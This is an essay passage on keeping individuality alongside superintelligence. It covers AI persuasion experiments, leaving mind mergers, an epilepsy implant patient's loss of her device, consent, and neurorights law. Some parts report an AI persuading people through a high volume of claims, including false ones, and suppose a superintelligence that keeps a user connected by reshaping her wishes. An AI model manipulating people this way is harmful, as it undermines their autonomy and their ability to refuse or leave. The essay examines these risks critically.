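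Research on older technologies is just as mixed. In 2011 Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, but parts of that result have repeatedly failed to replicate. A meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, and two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, found that calculators improved pupils' skills. Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, told Time (2026) that he doubted AI would cause widespread deskilling.

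A calculator, though, leaves its user to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might differ because it takes over composing the thought, but they treat this as a hypothesis with early and weak support. Hanne would be less able to govern herself if she could no longer weigh an offer without the system. She would still have the right to refuse its advice but might have no grounds for doing so.

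### Persuasion by text

The strongest evidence that text alone can influence people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. In the first, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

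| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

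The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, and the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

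In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The AI could therefore change people's donations as well as their stated beliefs.

Most of the change didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after about four and a half months. A single conversation evidently doesn't change anyone's character. But Hanne would consult her system every day, which could renew an effect long before it faded.

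The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers, and people may resist persuasion more, or less, in ordinary life. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade. An assistant without that aim might use the same amount of information to leave Hanne better informed, if the information was accurate and she could take it in. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to these systems, the companies behind them could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Control over the system's goals therefore matters even to users who will never connect anything to their brains.

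### From chatbots to a superintelligence

Present chatbots show that communicating with an AI through text can affect people's opinions and character, but they are a poor guide to how strongly a superintelligence would do so. A superintelligence might even make people more distinct. Current models make essays alike partly because they offer many people the same few ideas, but a system that understood Hanne well could help her say what only she would say. The non-native speakers who gained by working in their first language show that assistance and variety can go together.

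Most experiments also leave the person in charge. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly studied people who write with AI suggestions. It examines the opposite case, in which AI runs most of the process and a person contributes at one stage. Work with a superintelligence would probably look more like this, so findings about a student who accepts or rejects a phrase may not apply to someone who approves a finished plan.

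Supervising today's AI tells us even less about what supervising a superintelligence would be like. People can sometimes catch a chatbot's mistakes because they know the subject. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Time that users need expertise to judge AI's answers but develop it only through the effort that AI lets them skip. With a superintelligence, even a lifelong expert might not be able to follow its reasons. Hanne could still judge whether it was pursuing the goals she had set, but only where she could see the results soon enough for her judgment to matter.

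The speed limit that worked in the persuasion experiments may not work with a superintelligence either. It worked because the AI's persuasiveness came from making many claims, and a superintelligence might need only one if it knew which would persuade Hanne. A slower exchange would still give her time to write down her own view before she asked. She could then compare it with her view afterwards and see how much it had changed, though not whether she had been right to change it.

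## Whether people could leave, refuse or stay partly connected

Anyone who only consults a superintelligence can leave by no longer asking it questions. With a tighter link, leaving gets harder as the person comes to rely on the link. Refusing to join could also get harder if people who join do better than people who don't. Private extensions, temporary links and links with private levels would therefore last only if people could loosen them and weren't under constant pressure to tighten them.

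### What separation would take

To leave, Hanne would first have to switch off the link, which is the easy part. She would also need to keep her own memories, be able to cope without the system and still want to go.

Whether Hanne could take her memories with her depends on the design. If Sotala and Valpola are right, cutting the wires between two brains would leave each with only its own memories. An exocortex that supported several trains of thought would be harder to divide, because learning in any of them would alter the same connections. Designers could label each memory with the person it came from, but some memories would belong to more than one person. Suppose Hanne and her brother have spent years going over an old quarrel together from both sides. If each takes a copy of those shared memories, each leaves with some of the other's private feelings, but if the system deletes them,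 both lose part of their own past.

Closing a link also can't undo what people learned through it. Sotala and Valpola point out that people might refuse to join because others have trusted them with secrets, as Hanne's father trusted her. If her brother found out through the link what their father had told her, he would still know it after she left.

Someone who left a merger suddenly could lose memories stored outside her brain. Several mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and according to Sotala and Valpola, the hemisphere that slept doesn't remember what happened in that time until both have been awake together. A person leaving a merger might likewise need a handover period in which her brain took in those memories.

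Hanne's abilities might recover better if she left slowly. An adult who loses the cortical area for colour vision stays colour-blind, whereas a young child's brain would probably adapt. Sotala and Valpola note, however, that even adult brains can adapt surprisingly well to changes that happen slowly enough. Hanne could reduce her use of the link over several months, or maintain her skills by working without it one day a week. But Sandberg expects frequent joining and leaving to disrupt a group that needs close mental coordination. The other members would therefore have a reason to discourage these weekly breaks, even though they help her stay able to leave.

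Hanne's wish to leave might not survive either. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that join to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They may then want to split, but only if both views survive in the joined mind. If the superintelligence's wish to keep Hanne were much stronger than her wish to go, hers might disappear before she could act on it. So if nobody ever asked to leave a merger, the members might be content, or the merger might have removed their wish to leave. If Hanne were fully absorbed, only the whole could decide to release her. It would have to build a separate individual from her memories and traits, and whether that individual was Hanne would depend on which theory of survival is right.

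People who separated after joining minds would also have to divide their debts. Sotala and Valpola ask what happens if a joined mind signs a contract and then splits. Suppose Hanne and her brother borrow money to buy a neighbour's field while joined, and separate a year later. Leaving would be risky for both if each owed the whole debt, but if neither owed it, banks would probably stop lending to joined minds. It would help them to agree on the terms of separation before joining.

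### A patient who lost her implant

Some evidence about leaving comes from an Australian trial in which surgeons gave fifteen people with epilepsy an implant that warned them of coming seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings through the neck to a transmitter below the collarbone. Software that had learned each patient's brain activity then displayed the risk of a seizure on a handheld device, so the patient could take medication or move somewhere safe.

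Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, report interviews with six of the patients. One woman, Patient 6, had always disliked her epilepsy and blamed it for depression and teasing. She said the device felt "like an alien at first", but gradually "it became me", and "With this device I found myself." She could bake and bathe safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

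Patient 6 was Rita Leggett. She had had epilepsy since birth and received the implant at 49, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. She had lived with the device for about two years when its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. The battery lasted only three years, the Star-Telegram reports, so the implant had to come out. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers. She described it as "a part of me" that nothing could replace, according to *Consent in flux*. A later case report on her, *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), describes lasting harm from the removal. The three researchers knew of no earlier report of a patient whose sense of control over her own life stayed disrupted after losing such a device.

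Leggett wanted to stay connected but couldn't, because a company failed to find investors. She had no control over that, and anyone who stored half their memory with a commercial provider would run the same risk. People usually worry about the opposite problem, that someone who merges will be unable to leave.

Leggett's case is weak evidence about other people. Patient 3 had the same kind of implant and hated it. She had coped with epilepsy partly by pretending it didn't exist, and a device that was "always beeping and always red" made that impossible. She felt she had no control, and became depressed. Patient 4 ignored the warnings, and Patient 1 gained confidence but did not feel like a different person. Gilbert and colleagues say their findings don't generalise to a larger population. Leggett also seems to have given her account after the device was removed, and missing it may have affected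 how she remembered it.

It is also unclear whether she lost part of herself, as she said, or lost reliable warnings and the freedom that came with them. A driver who loses her licence might also say that she no longer feels like herself. Researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving Leggett equally accurate warnings from a wristband. If she had felt whole again, the warnings would have been what mattered. A presentation by Gilbert quotes another implant user who compared removal to "losing your own identity again".

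Leggett's implant indicated only how likely a seizure was, and it had no aims. It still became so important to her that she experienced its removal as an injury. A superintelligence that helped with every decision might well be harder to give up, but Patient 3 shows that some people would want to get rid of it as soon as they could.

### Agreeing to become someone else

Leggett agreed to join the trial before she knew what living with the device would be like. *Consent in flux* distinguishes two questions. One is whether the patient understood and freely accepted the plan when she signed. The other is whether her agreement to a later removal still has authority once the device has become part of how she acts. A patient can give valid consent at the start and still have good reason to reconsider the removal.

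*Consent in flux* argues that long-term brain implants can differ from other experiences that change what people want, such as childbirth and serious illness, because they connect directly to the brain, the user comes to depend on them, and removal may take away something she experiences as part of her own agency. It recommends asking a study participant for consent again when she can control the device reliably, when it starts to affect her daily life or sense of self, when the study is about to end, and whenever she says she wants to keep or remove it. Under this proposal, a participant who left the study would normally keep the implant if she could decide for herself, wanted to keep it, could do so safely, and had someone to maintain it.

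Keeping an implant has its own risks, such as infection, loss of the maker's support, and costs that nobody has agreed to pay. Small administrative choices can also push patients towards removal. The Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive interface, and *Consent in flux* warns that removal may become the default because there is no matching arrangement for keeping one.

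These proposals make sense for a device without aims of its own, but they could be dangerous with a superintelligence. They count a user's feeling that the device is part of her, and her distress at losing it, as reasons to let her keep it. A superintelligence that aimed to keep Hanne connected could cause both the feeling and the distress. If her latest wishes always outweighed her earlier ones, it could keep her connected by changing what she wanted.

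Hanne could try to protect herself by ordering in advance that the link close after a year, whatever she said by then. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Morente Parra combines this image with the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, to describe someone who makes a commitment and then changes. *Consent in flux* cites Hurst and Bobier, who argue that such contracts should not override a competent patient who has changed her mind, since changing one's mind isn't a sign of incompetence. That objection is good when doctors can judge her competence independently of the device, but weaker when the device may be doing some of her reasoning during the assessment.

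Another approach would be to close the link for a month every year and let Hanne decide, while disconnected, whether to reopen it. She wouldn't be a neutral judge then either. She might rejoin out of distress, like a smoker on the first day without cigarettes, or because the system had shaped her wishes before the link closed. But wanting the link both while connected and after the distress had passed would be better evidence than either wish alone. If the two wishes conflicted, she would usually be wise to stay disconnected, because she could still rejoin later, whereas if she rejoined now she might not be able to leave. Staying disconnected would make less sense if she were dying and the link could save her.

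Some members might never consent to joining. Sandberg thinks a collective could raise new members inside the link from the start, and that they would fit in better than people who joined as adults. These members would have no earlier life to return to and no independent skills to recover. Parents could not simply rely on a child's later approval, because the link would have helped form the person who gave it.

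### How competition could favour merging

Sotala and Valpola argue that people who care about their separate identity might lose out. Success at work barely affects how many descendants people have, but an upload could use its wages to buy computing power and copy itself, or an employer could pay for permission to copy it. If the best worker in a profession were only a tenth of a percent better than the next best, every employer might choose a copy of the best one. The copies would inherit its preferences, including any willingness to be copied or merged.

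Merging could make uploads more productive, because they would share knowledge and could trust each other completely. Two minds with different aims could also merge to form an alliance that neither could betray. Minds determined to preserve their identity would give up these advantages and multiply more slowly, so minds that didn't care about their identity would eventually become the majority.

Sotala and Valpola report a related argument from Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on how uploads might evolve into superorganisms, groups whose members serve the whole much as cells serve a body. Some uploads might regard the deletion of one copy as no worse than brief amnesia. Researchers could experiment on copies of them, delete the failures and run more of the successes. Such experiments could also solve many of the technical problems of merging. Uploads that valued every copy's survival would refuse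 to take part and might fall behind.

If uploads who are willing to merge multiply faster than those who refuse, their eventual share depends heavily on how long that advantage lasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that one upload in 1,000 is willing, and that the number of willing uploads grows by 20% a year while the number of others stays the same. The two groups would be equal after about 38 years, and after 76 years about 99.9% of uploads would be willing. If the advantage ended after ten years, the willing would still make up only about 0.6%. In both cases, the share who refuse would shrink without anyone having to change their mind or die. But those who refuse could also disappear if the others bid up the price of computing power until they couldn't afford to keep running.

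The argument applies much less to Hanne, who has a biological brain and can't spend her income on copies of herself. It also depends on merged minds being the best workers available. If Alexander is right that people will add nothing to what machines can do, employers would copy the machines instead. Hanne would then gain no competitive advantage by merging, and people who had merged to keep up would be in much the same position as those who had refused.

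In Principia Cybernetica's manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn predict that most people would choose to remain "human plankton" rather than integrate. They compare life to a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises. Complex organisms did not replace simple ones, and most living matter still consists of single-celled and primitive creatures such as plankton. They still expect the integrated minority to control the universe, because reaching distant stars might take ten, twenty or fifty human generations, and only immortal beings could make such journeys.

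The last step doesn't follow. Space travel might require very long lives, but someone could live for thousands of years without sharing a mind with anyone, and machines could make the journey without people. Who will control Earth matters more to someone who wants to keep growing pears, and the forecast barely covers that.

Sandberg uses the same biological facts to argue that collectives might not win. Single-celled organisms and solitary animals still outnumber their more integrated counterparts, so integration evidently doesn't drive out every other way of life. He adds that collectives would attract outsiders who exploited them, and that harmful ideas could spread very quickly through a closely linked group. In both his account and the manifesto, the unintegrated could survive in large numbers. But people who refused to merge could be numerous and still have no influence over what happened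 to them, just as plankton have no influence over how humans fish.

### What could keep refusal possible

Governments could restrict merging or forbid employers to demand it. Sotala and Valpola say governments might restrict merging if it gave people such an advantage at work that everyone else felt forced to do it too. They doubt that a restriction would last if merging were very useful and hard to police, and armies might want merging for espionage or for coordinating troops. A ban would be easier to enforce if merging required brain surgery and equipment from a few companies than if it required only a software connection between uploads.

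The difficulty of coordination is a weaker protection. It could stop a group from growing indefinitely, so there might be many groups instead of one, but someone who wanted to join none of them would still have to compete with all of them. A superintelligence at the centre would also weaken this limit.

Collectives might have a reason to leave unwilling people alone. Sandberg thinks members who joined against their will would cause more trouble than their extra mental capacity was worth. However, this reasoning applies only if those members keep their own minds. A collective that wanted a person's body or brain tissue, but not her skills, could erase whatever made her resist.

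People would find it easier to stay partly connected if doing so gave them most of the benefits of merging. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people could copy skills and memories from a common library without taking on anyone else's desires, though they don't know whether knowledge can be separated from values. They also suggest that an upload could let a copy merge while the original stayed separate. If Hanne could get a grower's forty years of experience from a library, she would have little reason to share her mind to get it. But if the most valuable results required minds to exchange unfinished thoughts, people would still be under pressure to link more closely.

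A superintelligence could also protect people who didn't merge by guaranteeing them land, an income and safety from those who had. This might take very little of its resources, and Hanne wouldn't have to compete at all. But she would depend on a protector whose goals she couldn't control, and she couldn't enforce the guarantee if those goals changed. She could keep her own mind and her orchard but have no say in what happened elsewhere.

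### Losing influence without merging

People could lose their say over institutions even if nobody merged with a superintelligence. AI researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which institutions need people less and less and therefore stop responding to them. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, people would have less leverage over both, even if no AI tried to seize power.

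Suppose the growers in Hanne's district pay most of the local taxes and employ half the town. The council listens to them because it would suffer if they left. Once automated farms pay the taxes and need no workers, the council can run roads and water supplies to suit the farms. Hanne can still vote, but the candidates may rely on AI advisers and on money from the farms' owners, and her neighbours may get their opinions from the same few systems. All four parts of her individuality may still be intact within her own household, and nobody has entered her mind.

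Refusing to merge is not enough to preserve a person's influence. Some advocates would say that this is why people should merge, so that they become part of whatever makes the decisions. That helps only if the merged system still needs their judgement. If it doesn't, people who merged would lose as much influence as those who refused, and they would also find it harder to leave. People could work together to keep human votes, property rights and oversight effective, which would protect both groups. These efforts could still fail if rival countries or companies gained by abandoning them.

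### What the law protects

Laws to protect the mind have so far dealt mainly with data and medical devices. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four "neurorights": cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which protects a person's sense of remaining the same over time. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a customer and former senator who had championed the amendment.

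The ruling would help someone who wanted a company to erase recordings of her brain activity. It would help less against a superintelligence that had already learned from them, since deleting the recordings might not remove what it had learned. A headset that only records also raises fewer problems than a link that changes what its user thinks.

In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which *Consent in flux* describes as the first of its kind. It sets out principles to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty, but it doesn't bind governments as a treaty would. China issued ethical guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces in 2024, rules for medical research on neurotechnology in 2025, and standards for reviewing clinical studies in January 2026. In March 2026 it approved NEO, an implant that helps people with paralysed limbs to use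 a hand. According to *Consent in flux*, NEO was the first invasive interface approved for routine clinical use in any country. The Chinese rules let people withdraw from research at any time but don't define withdrawal for someone who wants to keep the implant.

Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, use Leggett's case to show that regulations leave unclear what duties researchers and sponsors have after a trial ends. They analyse her loss under theories that allow a device to be part of someone's mind and under theories that confine the mind to the organism. The choice of theory matters because removing part of a mind seems graver than taking back equipment.

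The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental as well as physical integrity, but scholars disagree about what mental integrity covers. On the broadest definition, anyone who changes another person's mental states without consent violates it, which would include almost everyone who wears perfume. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, proposes a narrower definition, which also requires that the change bypass the person's reasoning and cause mental harm. Information that reached Hanne through a link would not violate her mental integrity if she could question it before it changed her beliefs. Thousands of tiny nudges that made her want to sell the orchard probably would, if she hadn't agreed to them and they caused her mental harm.

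Consent is the weak point of this approach. If Hanne agreed to unlimited influence when she joined, she would have no claim under Cassinadri's test, however much the link later harmed her. Zohny and colleagues, whose view Cassinadri discusses, argue that a brain treatment can damage someone's mental integrity by alienating her from her own mental states, even if she chose it autonomously. If they are right, the law might have to limit what people can agree to. Inglese and Lavazza (2021), in *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, consider people who don't want protection from neurotechnology at all. A government that forced protection on them to preserve their autonomy would be overriding their own choice.

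The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz doubts that new rights are necessary, because existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. His argument is strongest for cases where someone reads or alters Hanne's mind without permission. Neither the existing rights nor the proposed new ones clearly help her if banks, employers and clinics decide to deal only with people who have a link. She would need something more like a right to ordinary access, which would require essential services to remain available to people who use only a keyboard, a telephone or a service counter.
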